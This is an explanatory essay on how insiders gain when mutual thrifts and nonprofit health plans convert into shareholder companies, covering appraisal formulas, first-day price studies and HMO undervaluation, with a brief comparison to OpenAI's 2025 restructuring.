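# Insider gains when mutuals and charities become companies, and the risks for AI labs

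## Organizations without shareholders and how they become companies

A conversion turns an organization without shareholders into a company that has them. Savings banks, insurers and health plans have converted, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, went through a version of the process in October 2025. Organizations without shareholders usually hold a surplus, which is net worth built up over the years that no individual can sell. Conversion puts the surplus into shares, which individuals can sell, so somebody has to decide who gets the shares and what they pay.

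Green Point Savings Bank in New York converted in the winter of 1993–94. It had 246,000 depositors, $6.4 billion in assets and no shareholders. Its trustees proposed terms that included $21 million in stock and $26 million in stock options for themselves and the bank's managers, according to American Banker's *Green Point Depositors Barely Approve IPO*. The plan needed 75% of the votes cast and got 75.8%, and depositors left about half of the eligible votes unused. The state then approved the sale but rejected a package for the insiders that Reference for Business, in its history of the company, puts at about $30 million. The bank raised $786 million in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to outside investors.

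### Members and charitable purposes

Green Point was a mutual, an organization that belongs to its customers and has no outside shareholders. These customers, called members, are the depositors of a savings bank or the policyholders of an insurer. A mutual has no shares to issue, so it generally adds to its capital by keeping its profits, as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, notes in *Mutual Institutions*.

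American savings banks began as something close to charities. Leading citizens founded them to encourage city wage-earners to save, served as unpaid trustees and chose their own successors. Savings and loan associations were more like cooperatives, whose members pooled their money and often drew lots to decide who got the next loan to build a house. *Mutual-to-Stock Conversions of State Nonmember Savings Banks* (1994), an FDIC notice asking the public how to reform conversions, describes this history.

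A nonprofit has no owners, even in name. It may earn a profit, but the law bars it from handing that profit to the people who control it, a rule called the non-distribution constraint. Eldar and Ørberg, in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026), treat the rule as a commitment device that binds managers to spend the income on the charity's purpose. A purpose cannot vote or go to court, so in the United States the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, has to represent it.

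Mutuals and nonprofits therefore face different claims when they convert. Members of a mutual can argue that the surplus came from their business and that some of it should come back to them. A nonprofit's surplus has to stay in charitable use, usually through a conversion foundation, a new charity that receives the old organization's value in cash or shares and makes grants from it. Officials have sometimes confused the two claims. In 1995, Georgia passed a law that let the state's nonprofit Blue Cross health insurer become a company without any duty to use its assets for the public, and the insurance commissioner approved a distribution of stock to policyholders, much as if the insurer had been a mutual. Community groups sued. According to Consumer Reports' *Considering Causes*, the insurer settled by agreeing to put about $80 million into a new charitable foundation.

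Even in mutuals, the members' claim is weaker than the word "owned" suggests. The FDIC called "Who owns mutuals?" the most vexing question in the field and suspected that it was the wrong one. The agency preferred to ask who should receive the value if the trustees decide to convert, and it listed seven possible claimants: depositors, other creditors, borrowers, employees, trustees, the government or its insurance funds, and charities serving the community. Depositors had supplied the money and often had a vote on conversion, but they had borne no great risk since deposit insurance began. Most had also never expected a windfall, meaning value received in a conversion beyond what the recipient paid for it. Some observers told the agency that depositors had hardly a better claim than borrowers and looked like owners only because there were no others.

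In *Appeal of Concerned Corporators of the Portsmouth Savings Bank*, a New Hampshire case, a judge wrote that ownership is a bundle of rights and that an owner need not have all of them at once. So a depositor might have a right to share in a conversion without having any right to the surplus beforehand. The FDIC concluded that the division of the value was a political matter and raised the possibility of legislation. It received over 1,000 comments, most of them opposed to new rights for members. In its final rule that November, the FDIC dropped the idea and left any fundamental redesign to Congress and the states.

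### A surplus with no effective owner

When shareholders sell a company, they all gain from a higher price. A conversion has no such seller. The buyers want the shares cheap, and the managers who draw up the terms are often among the buyers. Members cannot sell their membership, and they lose it when they close their accounts. In many conversions they get a subscription right, a non-transferable right to buy shares before the public can, but this gives them a reason to want a low price too.

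Members also have little means of organizing. Rasmusen (1988), in *Mutual Banks and Stock Banks*, argues that scattered ownership doesn't fully explain this, because most stock companies have scattered owners too. In a stock company, however, somebody can buy up the shares and replace the managers, and the managers know it. Nobody can do this with deposits. Voting is a weak substitute. In 1968, 593 of the 18,704,879 policyholders of Prudential, the life insurer, voted. When a member of one savings association asked for a list of the other members shortly before an annual meeting, the managers refused and refunded his deposit. He took them to court in 1958 and lost.

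Republic New York, another bank, tried to take over Green Point and offered Green Point's depositors a special payment of $100 million. Republic had no official way to approach the depositors, so it went to the newspapers. Its president complained of unanswered letters and of fax machines "disconnected in the middle of a transmission". Green Point's management replied that the payment was illegal and essentially a bribe, and each side accused the other of chasing a windfall, according to American Banker's *N.Y. thrift is pressured to weigh hostile bid*. Several depositors sued for a vote on the offer, but the vote that took place was on the trustees' own plan.

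Trustees have a legal duty to look after the surplus, and a conscientious board can press for a good price. But the FDIC thought that some boards had read this duty "rather loosely", and even a careful board is bargaining with money that isn't its own. The attorney general is responsible for checking a nonprofit's board, but the office often lacks the staff and training to do so. Consumer Reports estimates that reviewing a single conversion can take hundreds of hours, and an independent valuation of a health plan can easily cost six figures. Buyers, meanwhile, hire leading investment banks and law firms.

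### How insiders gain

The insiders of a converting organization are its directors, managers and employees. They can gain in three ways, and a single conversion can offer all three.

The simplest way for insiders to gain from a conversion is to buy shares at a price they influence. In a 1992 example from Simons, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, a savings bank with an existing surplus of $5 per share sells its shares at $10. Each buyer pays $10 and receives a claim on $15 of net worth, because there are no earlier shareholders to claim the $5. The lower the total price of the shares, the more of the old surplus goes with each dollar paid in. Simons reports that fewer than 5% of depositors, on average, used their right to buy, while managers and directors took 20% of all conversion shares. In later guidance, the FDIC described past cases in which insiders had helped set the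 offer price well below the bank's true value or had obtained more than a fair share of the stock.

Insiders can also receive pay, bonuses, free shares or options because of the change. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. If the fixed price is $10 and the share rises to $13, the option is worth at least $3. If the share falls below $10, the holder can let the option lapse. Boards used to fix the option price at the conversion price. The FDIC pointed out that this gave the people in charge a reason to set that price low. At Green Point the chairman, Thomas Johnson, stood to get $2 million of stock free and options on another $4 million. Such grants dilute other shareholders, which means that each one's fraction of the company shrinks when it issues new shares. If somebody owns 10 of a company's 100 shares and the company gives 25 new shares to its managers,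 that person's stake falls from 10% to 8%.

The remaining way for insiders to gain is through control. Rasmusen observes that a mutual's manager is hard to remove but cannot sell his job. Conversion in effect lets him sell it, because he gets favorable treatment in the stock sale and gives up his job security to the new shareholders. Some arrangements let insiders keep that security. The FDIC worried that a converted bank's directors might run a charitable foundation that held a controlling block of the bank's shares. It worried more about mutual holding companies, where it saw more room for insider abuse than in an ordinary conversion. In that structure, a mutual parent keeps the majority of the converted bank's shares and outside investors can buy only the rest.

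A gain to insiders does not prove bad faith. Simons found that, among New England savings banks whose share price had fallen by the end of 1987, insiders had added to their holdings at 14 and reduced them at five. The insiders who bought were putting their own money into a falling market, so they look more overconfident than dishonest. There is also a case for paying managers who have spent decades on modest salaries and whose jobs become harder and less secure after a conversion. The FDIC accepted raises, and bonuses for the extra work, on the condition that they counted as compensation. It objected to the people who control the transaction having a claim on the surplus itself.

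### Reasons for converting

Boards most often say they are converting to raise capital. A mutual can fund its growth only from profits and borrowing, and a nonprofit can add donations. A company can also sell shares, or use them instead of cash to buy a competitor. Green Point's board wanted money for acquisitions. According to unnamed sources in American Banker's *Brooklyn brouhaha*, the bank's chief executive, Michael Gagliardi, lost his job because he thought it already had enough capital. The board used the money in 1995, when the bank paid some $600 million for 60 branches and moved into Manhattan. Kaiser Permanente, the largest nonprofit health maintenance organization in the United States, considered converting in the same decade, but its chief executive decided that it already had adequate capital.

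Stock also helps an employer hire. A nonprofit cannot offer options or a share of the profits, which puts it at a disadvantage in competing for managers and specialists.

Economists have tended instead to stress that shareholders discipline managers. In Rasmusen's account, the law limits the pay of a mutual's manager, so he takes his reward in less efficient forms, such as a comfortable office, an easy pace and jobs for relatives. Shareholders can dismiss such a manager, or tie his pay to a share price that outside analysts watch. But Rasmusen's paper is mainly about why mutual banks flourished anyway. A manager who gains little from a lucky gamble and loses a pleasant job if the bank fails will lend cautiously. Before deposit insurance, savers who could not judge a bank's loans had good reason to prefer him.

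Evidence from New England partly supports this. Simons followed the 468 savings institutions there in 1983. By the time Simons wrote, 11% of those with shareholders had failed, against 4% of the mutuals, even though conversion had left them with far more capital. The new shareholders wanted a return, so managers lent quickly, with much of the money going to construction and apartment buildings just before the property market fell. Simons concludes that the main motive for converting was to take more risk, not to become more efficient. However, the banks that converted had already leaned toward riskier loans, so conversion was not the only cause of the higher failure rate.

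Hwang and Lund argue in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that a shared purpose can provide some of the discipline that shareholders would, by aligning employees with the organization and curbing self-serving managers. If they are right, a conversion that weakens the purpose also weakens that discipline.

### Where the AI labs fit

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and it resembles the health plans much more than the savings banks. ChatGPT users are only customers, with no vote and no right to subscribe for shares. The only claim competing with those of investors and staff was the charity's, and the attorneys general of the states concerned were the officials who could press it.

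The comparison with health plans is still imperfect, because a health plan's surplus is mostly a matter of money. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a company in which others already held financial claims, and it was supposed to use that control to see that advanced AI benefits humanity. Eldar and Ørberg distinguish nonprofits that own a business for its income, as the foundations behind Rolex and Novo Nordisk do, from those that own one to direct its conduct. They put the old OpenAI in the second group and see the 2025 restructuring as a move toward the first. Control over a company's conduct is harder to appraise than a stream of profits because it has no obvious market price.

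Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were never mutuals or nonprofits. Both began as public benefit corporations, a type of shareholder company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose. Such a company is not a charity, so an attorney general has no charitable assets to protect. Investors and staff own its value and may sell their shares. Founders and early employees gain from shares they have held since the company was small, and the company's charter and shareholders are the main limits on how they may use their control.

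## American savings banks, 1955–2004: the right to buy and the insiders' gain

In 1974 the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated American savings and loan associations, decided that members of a mutual becoming a company should get a right to buy stock. Its earlier rules had promised them a share of the surplus. By the 1970s savings and loans and savings banks had become so similar that writers call both thrifts, and the 1974 model came to cover both. The model also explains why people who bought shares in converting thrifts, including insiders, so often made money on the first day of trading.

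### From a payout to a right to buy

Only about thirty thrifts converted between 1945 and 1955. The Bank Board then stopped conversions until 1961 and again from 1963 to 1974, according to *Conversions and Capital of Mutual Thrifts* (Crofton, Dopico and Wilcox, 2012). Between the two bans, 24 thrifts converted, all but one in Illinois, and eight of the 24 had failed by 1968.

The Bank Board's 1961 rules followed a model called free distribution, in which members receive the surplus without paying for it. Members holding two-thirds of the deposits had to take part in the vote, and two-thirds of the votes had to favor the plan. The thrift then paid out its surplus in cash, in proportion to deposits, and sold new shares worth at least 5% of its deposits. For example, a thrift with $100 million in assets, $94 million in deposits and a $6 million surplus pays its members $6 million and sells $6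 million of stock. If the members spend the whole payout on the stock, they own as individual shareholders what they used to own together, and the balance sheet is unchanged.

Anyone could become a member by opening an account. In this example the payout is about 6.4 cents per dollar deposited, so someone who moved $10,000 into the thrift just before the cut-off date would collect about $640 for very little effort. Members of Congress worried about such "professional depositors", and about money rushing out of other thrifts into those that looked likely to convert. Older members had a grievance too, because a customer of twenty years got no more per dollar than a newcomer, and someone who had closed an account the month before got nothing. Managers, who started the process, could also arrange it to their own advantage.

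In January 1973 the Bank Board tried to save free distribution by rewarding long-standing depositors. Members would get free shares, or cash if they asked for it. After a transitional period, deposits held five years before the conversion would determine 30% of the payout, deposits held four years before would determine 25%, and so on down to 10% for those held one year before. Someone who had opened an account 18 months before the conversion would share only in the last 10%, and a depositor of six months would get nothing.

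The Bank Board dropped this approach within the year, though it looks like a fair answer to the complaint about fast money. The Board proposed what researchers now call the standard conversion in December 1973 and adopted it in March 1974. A converting thrift could no longer give its surplus away but had to sell stock equal to its appraised value, and members received only subscription rights. If the stock was fairly priced, the right to buy it would be worth little, and nobody would move deposits to get it. The new model also brought in more capital. In the example above, a free distribution leaves the thrift's net worth at $6 million, while a sale without a payout increases it.

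The argument that thrifts needed to convert to raise capital was weaker than it looked. In 1977 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, proposed letting mutual thrifts count subordinated debt (bonds repaid only after depositors) as capital. The FDIC already allowed this for savings banks. The Bank Board refused, then used the thrifts' thin capital as an argument for converting. GAO's *Converting Savings And Loan Associations From Mutual To Stock Ownership* (1979) looked at 16 associations that had given capital as a main reason for converting. By the Bank Board's own projections, five of them could have met their capital requirements for another 5 to 21 years without converting.

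### Paying $6 million for $12 million

Under the 1974 rules, the thrift with the $6 million surplus pays its members nothing. An appraiser values it at $6 million, and it sells that much stock. The money stays in the bank, so its net worth rises to $12 million, and the people who bought the stock own all of it. The investor Peter Lynch, whom Crofton and colleagues quote, compared this to buying a car and finding your own check in the glove compartment.

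Members as a group would lose nothing if they all bought stock in proportion to their deposits, but very few bought any. In the early conversions for which GAO had figures, an average of 3.8% of members did, and about half of the account holders it questioned either didn't understand the conversion or had no interest in it. Members who don't buy leave their part of the surplus to those who do. They keep only a claim on a liquidation account, which records the surplus at the date of conversion and would pay the old depositors ahead of the shareholders if the bank were ever liquidated. A member's claim shrinks as he withdraws money and ends when he closes his account.

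Insiders soon learned to exploit the rights to buy stock. At some thrifts, managers built up their savings accounts before the record date, when each depositor's balance determined how much stock he could buy. Two conversion plans limited every depositor to 1% of the shares and required a syndicate of managers to buy whatever remained. Another thrift kept its own register of share transfers, so its managers knew about every offer to buy or sell, and over several months they bought more than 95% of the stock that other holders sold. By the end of 1977 managers had acquired control of 22 of the 29 converted associations, in seven cases by buying shares after the offering. In March 1979 the Bank Board tightened the limits so that no person or group acting together could subscribe for more than 5% of the shares, and officers and directors together could take no more than 25%.

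These limits shared out the gain differently. They did nothing to its size, which depended on the price.

### Why a better appraisal does not help

If buyers get too much for their money, the natural remedy is to charge them more. Colantuoni (1998), in *Mutual-to-Stock Conversions*, explains why this fails. After the sale, the bank is worth what it was worth before, plus the money raised, plus any extra value from growth that the new money makes possible. The buyers own all of it and have paid only for the money. So:

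percent gain = (prior value + new growth value) / proceeds

Carow, Cox and Roden (2007), in *The Role of Insider Influence in Mutual-to-Stock Conversions*, give the formula in this form and credit the model behind it to Ronald Masulis, who studied the early conversions. Suppose a thrift has a surplus of $10 million and no special prospects for growth. If it raises $1 million, the buyers gain $10 million, or 1,000%. If it could raise $1 billion, they would gain the same $10 million, or 1%.

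An ordinary company doesn't have this problem because its existing owners already hold shares. If its founders own a million shares worth $10 each and the company sells another million at $10, the company is then worth $20 million and the buyers own half of it, which is what they paid. A mutual has no existing shares, so its old value goes to the buyers too. A nonprofit without members would also give its surplus to investors if it sold them shares in itself and kept none for a charity.

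The gain is zero only if the prior value and the new growth value add up to zero. That means either the bank was worth nothing to begin with, or investors expect it to waste enough of the new money to cancel the old surplus.

### The regulators' formula

The Office of Thrift Supervision (1994), which had replaced the Bank Board in 1989, nevertheless told appraisers to set a price that would end the windfall. Its guidelines gave them formulas based on earnings, on book value and on assets. Book value is net worth as it stands in the accounts. If we leave out expenses and the borrowing of employee share plans, the book-value formula is:

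V = (P/B) × B / (1 − P/B)

Here V is the amount of stock to sell, B is the thrift's book value before the conversion, and P/B is the ratio of share price to book value at similar publicly traded thrifts. The appraiser chooses V so that the market value of the converted bank should equal what the buyers paid. After the sale the bank will have a book value of B + V, so if similar thrifts trade at 70 cents per dollar of book value, the market should value it at 0.7 × (B + V). The formula comes from setting this equal to V.

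With B = $10 million and P/B = 0.7, V comes to $23.3 million. The bank then has a book value of $33.3 million, and 70% of that is $23.3 million, so the buyers break even. But if the market pays the full book value, they have gained $10 million on $23.3 million, or 43%. The result changes quickly with the ratio that the appraiser picks:

| P/B used by the appraiser | Stock sold | Book value afterwards | Gain if the market pays full book value |
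|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $10.0 million | $20.0 million | 100% |
| 0.7 | $23.3 million | $33.3 million | 43% |
| 0.9 | $90.0 million | $100.0 million | 11% |

As the ratio approaches 1, the amount of stock a thrift must sell grows without limit. Over 1991–2004 the average ratio at listed thrifts was 97.7%, according to Carow and colleagues. To sell at that ratio, a thrift with $10 million of book value would have had to sell about $425 million of stock. Converting thrifts instead sold at an average of 66.6% of book value. The guidelines acknowledged that appraisers might have trouble valuing a thrift with a high net worth.

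The earnings formula has the same flaw, though it is harder to see. Suppose that investors pay $10 for each dollar of yearly profit, that the thrift earns $1 million a year, and that it will earn 6% on the new money. The formula then gives an issue of $25 million. The new money brings in $1.5 million a year, total profit is $2.5 million, and ten times that is $25 million, so again the buyers break even. But investors who pay $10 for a dollar of profit want a return of 10%. At 6%, the $25 million is worth only $15 million to them. The formula therefore values the new money at $10 million less than the buyers paid, and that is exactly what the old bank was worth. An appraiser who assumed 5% would get an issue of only $20 million, so a low estimate of the yield lowered the sale price. The Office of Thrift Supervision complained that appraisers too often based the yield on what the money would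 earn in its first 30 or 90 days.

*Regulatory Misconceptions in Pricing Thrift Conversions* (Unal, 1995) derived this result for the general case. The equations yield a positive price for a sound thrift only if it invests the proceeds at a loss that exactly offsets its old surplus. Unal worked through five real conversions and argued that appraisers had to use fictitious numbers to get an answer.

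That criticism is hard to answer for a healthy bank in a normal market, but investors did value some of the new money at less than its full amount. The averages in Carow and colleagues, a sale at 66.6% of book value and a first-day gain of 20.8%, suggest that shares ended the first day at about 80 cents per dollar of book value. Colantuoni divided each thrift's prior equity by its proceeds to get an expected gain, and the actual gains fell well short of it: 17.0% against 60.9% in 1995, and 55.2% against 86.6% in 1998. Colantuoni's explanation is that the offer price already included part of the old equity. Investors may also have expected the banks to use the money badly, as many in New England had done. Carhill and Hasan (1997), in *Mutual to stock conversion, information cost, and thrift performance*, found very poor long-run returns on converted thrifts and attributed them mainly to the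 extra running costs of being a stock company. Because these costs were predictable, they thought the shares might even have been overpriced.

So Colantuoni goes a little too far in calling some rise in price a "mathematical certainty". It is certain only if the new money is worth about what the buyers paid in. In his data, the worst conversion of 1987–1993 opened with a loss of 13%. An appraiser who could predict exactly how much investors would discount the new money could in principle set a price that left no gain, but that requires forecasting investor sentiment, and appraisers weren't good at much simpler judgments. When GAO reviewed 16 appraisals in the 1970s, it found that thrifts of about $15 million, $50 million and $300 million had all been compared with the same association, which had over $500 million in assets. Another appraiser had rejected that association as too large to compare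 with a thrift of $150 million. Some appraisers took discounts of up to 30% without showing clearly where they came from. A Bank Board official said that the agency questioned an appraiser's method and completeness but not his judgment.

### Why insiders might want a small issue

The buyers share the bank's existing value, which is fixed, so the less stock the bank sells, the more they gain on each dollar they invest. Suppose a mutual is worth $50 million before it converts. If it sells $200 million of stock, the buyers own a bank worth $250 million and gain 25%. If it sells $100 million, they own a bank worth $150 million and gain 50%. A group of insiders with $10 million to invest makes $2.5 million in the larger issue and $5 million in the smaller one.

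Insiders have an incentive to keep the issue small because their cash is limited. Most managers are not rich enough to buy all the shares they are entitled to, so a smaller issue lets them own more of the bank. If they could always buy 5% of the issue, they would collect 5% of the $50 million, or $2.5 million, whatever the issue's size, and the smaller issue would only halve the money they needed to invest.

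A larger issue would be more attractive to insiders if the extra $100 million let the bank make loans worth more than they cost, because buyers would share in that gain. But for the insiders in this example to prefer the larger issue, the extra $100 million would have to create more than $50 million of new value, which would be hard for a savings bank. Managers may have other reasons to want a large issue, such as a bigger bank to run and more security in running it. Regulators also wanted thrifts to have plenty of capital, because it protects the deposit insurance fund.

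An independent appraiser valued the thrift and the regulator reviewed the result, but managers could still affect the size of the issue. They influenced the choice of appraiser and underwriter, and could set the final amount up to 15% above or below the appraisal. For a thrift with a prior value of $50 million and an appraisal of $150 million, the buyers' gain would be 29% at the top of that range and 39% at the bottom. The price per share mattered little, because thrifts typically picked a round figure such as $8 or $10 and adjusted the number of shares to reach the total.

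In 1994 the Office of Thrift Supervision recognized the danger that converting mutuals have "no sellers, only buyers". It argued that conversions should therefore need a smaller discount than the 11% or so by which ordinary new issues were then underpriced. That was right, but the lack of sellers also meant that little prevented a larger discount.

### What happened on the first day

Early studies found small gains. Masulis looked at 78 conversions from 1976 to 1983 and found an average first-day gain of 5.6%, and 11.4% after twenty days of trading, as Simons reports. (Colantuoni credits the 5.6% to a 1986 paper by Jordan, Verbrugge and Burns, apparently by mistake.) Maksimovic and Unal (1993), in *Issue Size Choice and "Underpricing" in Thrift Mutual-to-Stock Conversions*, found about the same in a larger sample. Later samples look very different:

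| Years of conversion | Number of thrifts | Average first-day gain | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1983 | 78 | 5.6% | Masulis |
| 1980–1988 | 287 | 5.0% | Maksimovic and Unal |
| 1987–1993 | 79 | 16.65% | Colantuoni |
| 1995–1998 | 143 | 23.94% | Colantuoni |
| 1991–2004 | 347 | 20.8% | Carow and colleagues |

The most likely cause of the change is that there was more surplus to capture. Thrifts had lent for up to thirty years at fixed rates and funded the loans with deposits whose rates followed the market. When interest rates soared in the late 1970s, they paid more on deposits than their old mortgages earned. Crofton and colleagues show that mutual thrifts' capital fell from about 7% of assets in 1970 to about 1% in 1987. Someone who bought new shares in such a bank was mostly replacing lost capital. The thrifts that survived rebuilt their capital, and those that converted between 1991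 and 2004 had more than 10% on average, so buyers got more existing value with their shares under the same formula.

The public noticed in 1993, when a series of newspaper articles described the pay and stock options that managers were getting in some large conversions under state law. The House Banking Committee introduced a bill that autumn. In October 1994 the Office of Thrift Supervision revised its guidelines but kept the formulas. Appraisers now had to justify their choices in full, use at least ten comparable thrifts, and swear that their fee didn't depend on the value they arrived at. The agency would watch the share price until the end of the second day of trading, and it could bar an appraiser who kept setting values too low.

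Gains did not fall after the revision of the appraisal guidelines. The average gain in Colantuoni's samples rose from 16.65% before the revision to 23.94% after it, and the 13 conversions of early 1998 averaged 59%. The increase may be smaller than this, because his averages for small, medium and large thrifts in the later period work out at about 20% overall, and the gain among small thrifts was no higher than before. The stock market was also booming, although ordinary new issues rose only 14% on average from 1990 to 1996. Nobody can say what the gains would have been under the old guidelines, but the revised appraisals came nowhere near the stated goal of ending the windfall.

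Colantuoni ran a regression on 124 conversions from 1994 to 1998 to find out what drove the gains. Each extra percentage point of prior equity relative to assets went with about 1.2 points more first-day gain, which fits the theory. When he added a separate effect for each year, the figure dropped to about 0.7 but remained statistically significant, which suggests that the boom accounted for part of the relationship. Thrifts that raised more money relative to their prior equity also had larger gains, although the formula predicts smaller ones. Colantuoni attributes this to big offerings attracting more attention from investors.

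Insiders could not sell their shares immediately to take a first-day gain. The rules of the 1970s made them hold the shares for three years, and later rules cut this to one. The wait mattered a lot in New England, where the offer prices managers had chosen looked very low for about a year and then roughly right. Simons found that 55 thrifts that had converted in 1986 stood an average of 62% above their offer price in March 1987. A year later, after the stock market crash, the 50 that still traded averaged 7% above it, and half of them were below it.

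### Were conversions any different from other offerings?

Cagle and Porter (1997), in *Conversions of Mutual Savings Institutions*, doubted that conversions produced a special windfall. They compared 107 conversions with 45 other stock offerings by banks and thrifts between 1982 and 1994. The shares rose by 7.0% on average in the conversions and by 5.7% in the other offerings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result held after they allowed for the size of the offering, the age of the institution, the underwriter's reputation and the volatility of the shares. They concluded that managers were not enriching themselves at the depositors' expense by setting prices too low.

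Their sample probably doesn't support that conclusion for the 1990s. It contains only fully underwritten offerings, in which an investment bank guarantees the sale. Most of the conversions that Carow and colleagues studied, from 1991 on, were sold on a best-efforts basis, in which the bank promises only to try to sell the shares. The sample is therefore likely to miss many of the lucrative ones. Cagle and Porter themselves cite another study that found average gains of 24% in 1992 and 29% in 1993. The comparison group is also weak, since only 12 of the 45 other offerings came from thrifts and the rest from commercial banks.

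Equal first-day gains in conversions and in founders' share sales would mean that buyers did equally well in both, but depositors could still have lost money. Founders who sell shares too cheaply lose their own money, and only on the shares they sell. In a conversion with the same percentage gain, the money comes from a surplus that none of the people arranging the sale own.

### Do insiders shrink the issue?

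Simons reports that insiders bought 20% of the shares, but one study found 5% in the mid-1980s and another found 10% for 1988–1997. If insiders bought 10% of the average conversion in Carow and colleagues, which raised $36.9 million and gained 20.8%, they made about $770,000 on paper as a group. They usually also received options on close to 10% of the shares, the regulator's ceiling. Shareholders voted on these option plans only six months or more after the offering, when the price already included the first-day gain.

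Sums like that are large enough to tempt a manager who helps set the price. Maksimovic and Unal looked for signs that managers had given in to this temptation in the conversions of 1980–1988, and their findings were fairly reassuring. Thrifts with better opportunities for growth chose larger issues and saw larger gains. Issues tended to be larger relative to the appraisal where insiders bought more. They found no sign that managers inflated the issue, at investors' expense, to have more money under their control. They concluded that insiders and outside investors wanted the same things.

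Carow and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion using later data on 347 conversions from 1991 to 2004, excluding partial sales by mutual holding companies. Insiders buy a larger share of some thrifts for ordinary reasons, such as when a thrift is small enough for its managers to afford more of it. The researchers therefore first predicted the insiders' share from public information such as the thrift's size, capital, growth and profits, and the state of the market. The difference between the predicted share and what insiders actually bought may reflect something that only they knew or did.

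Total insider buying had no clear link to the first-day gain, but unexpected buying did. For each percentage point that insiders bought above the predicted level, the gain was about half a percentage point higher and the issue was around 1.6% smaller.

Unexpected insider buying had no relation to profitability three years after the conversion, to the change in profitability compared with other thrifts, or to the three-year return on the shares, excluding the first day. If managers had bought heavily because they knew their bank had good prospects, and investors had bid up the price when they saw this, those banks should have done better later. The researchers concluded that insiders who planned to buy a lot had used their influence to keep the issue small.

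The evidence for this is good but indirect. Nobody observed a manager pressuring an appraiser, and insiders might also have sensed how eager investors would be without influencing the size of the issue. The sizes of the effects are compatible with both explanations playing a part. By the formula, an issue 1.6% smaller would raise a gain of 20.8% by about a third of a percentage point, and the measured rise was half a point. *The Pricing Of Thrift Conversions* supports Carow and colleagues, reporting evidence that thrifts chose their price in a way that benefited insiders.

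The earlier and later studies disagree less than they seem to. Both find that insiders do well when the other buyers do well, and Carow and colleagues stress that a smaller issue doesn't hurt new investors. It hurts the members who don't buy, whose losses the studies of share prices don't measure. The gain from keeping the issue small understandably shows up only later. When a thrift has hardly any surplus, a small issue captures hardly anything, and the only gain available comes from growth, which takes money. Insiders therefore had good reason to want a large issue at a weak thrift in 1983 but a small one at a strong thrift in 1997.

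Only some of the older results therefore still hold. The arithmetic of the surplus is the same for weak and strong thrifts, and so is the finding that few members buy. The small gains of the 1980s do not carry over to strong thrifts, and neither does the reassurance that Maksimovic and Unal drew from the behavior of insiders. Masulis had argued that thrifts converted for efficiency rather than to enrich anybody. That is plausible for the years he studied, since there was little to take, but it is much less safe to assume for a thrift with capital of 10% of its assets.

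### Proposals that regulators did not take up

Several people suggested ways of getting more of the surplus to members. Unal called for a halt to conversions until the appraisal rules had been examined, and lists transferable rights among the methods discussed over the years. These would have let a member who had no money for shares sell the right to buy them to someone who did. *Pricing IPOs of mutual thrift conversions* (Brewer, Evanoff and So, 2001) makes a more modest suggestion. Insiders can tell when shares are underpriced, so disclosing their orders could signal to unsophisticated depositors that they should use their rights.

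Colantuoni thought that regulators who wanted to keep windfalls small should find an entirely different way to distribute a thrift's net worth. The FDIC considered a redesign of its own but gave up the idea in 1994. According to Crofton and colleagues, it did so after the Office of Thrift Supervision objected.

The standard conversion has outlasted both agencies that created it. Credit unions began converting the same way in the 1990s, after first becoming mutual thrifts. In 2011 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, took over from the Office of Thrift Supervision, and the OCC's *Employment Contracts, Mutual to Stock Conversions* (2020) amended the conversion rules. The number of US mutual thrifts had already fallen from 3,856 in 1974 to 979 in 1995, and their share of all thrift assets from 84% to 17%.

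## Nonprofit health plans, 1980–1996: undervaluation and the California correction

Unlike members of a converting thrift, members of a nonprofit health plan had no right to buy its shares when it became a company. Anyone who wanted to convert a plan had to pay its full value to a charity. In the typical conversion of the 1980s, the plan's own executives were the buyers and proposed the price, which a state regulator had to approve.

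These plans were health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which charge members a fixed fee and provide care through certain doctors and hospitals. The federal HMO Act of 1973 offered grants only to nonprofit HMOs, and states at first prohibited for-profit ones. By the mid-1980s every state legislature except Minnesota's had allowed for-profit HMOs, and some let existing nonprofits convert. For-profit companies' share of the California HMO market rose from 16% in 1980 to 65% in 1994. These figures come from a 1996 American Prospect article by a co-director of the West Coast office of Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*. Consumers Union had fought undervalued conversions for over 12 years, so the article is a participant's account.

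### What the regulators counted

An HMO owns very little property, so book value was close to useless for pricing one, though it was a tolerable starting point for a thrift, whose assets are mostly loans. An HMO with 100,000 members who each pay $100 a month, and a 3% profit margin, would earn $3.6 million a year. At ten times earnings, a buyer would pay $36 million for it, even if its offices and computers were worth only $1 million. The buyer would be paying for the list of subscribers, the contracts with doctors and hospitals, and a name that employers recognize. According to The American Prospect, some regulators counted only the tangible property. Other valuations omitted the trademark, and most made no use of competing bids or stock prices.

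The article gives four examples of what happened next:

| Plan | Value at conversion | Later market value | Interval | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family Health Plan (FHP), California | $38 million | $135 million | two years | 3.6 |
| PacifiCare, California | $360,000 | $45 million | under a year | 125 |
| Greater Delaware Valley Health Care | $100,000 | $20 million | about two years | 200 |
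| Group Health Plan of Greater St. Louis | $4 million | $40 million | about a year | 10 |

The multiples exaggerate the regulators' mistakes, because the later market values include things to which the charity had no claim. An HMO that goes public usually sells new shares, and the cash it raises becomes part of its market value, as it does in a thrift. FHP went public in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Stock Sale May Raise Record $400 Million*. If it had raised $40 million, for example, the old business would account for $95 million of the $135 million, still two and a half times the approved value. HMOs were also gaining members quickly in these years, and an advocate would naturally pick conversions that had turned out well for the buyers. FHP's price is therefore arguable, since growth of 88% a year would explain the whole gap, and new money plus more ordinary growth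 might explain a good part of it.

PacifiCare's price is much harder to defend. The Lutheran Hospital Society founded the plan in 1975, and a company formed in 1983 succeeded it, according to ThinkAdvisor's *California OKs UnitedHealth PacifiCare Deal* (2005). The $360,000 price would have been right only if new money and less than a year of growth accounted for over 99% of the company's $45 million value.

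Over longer periods the comparison becomes meaningless, because no regulator in 1985 could have charged the buyers for what the company would be worth in 1997. California Healthline's *PacifiCare/FHP* reports that PacifiCare bought FHP that year for $2.2 billion and that the combined group expected revenue of $10 billion a year.

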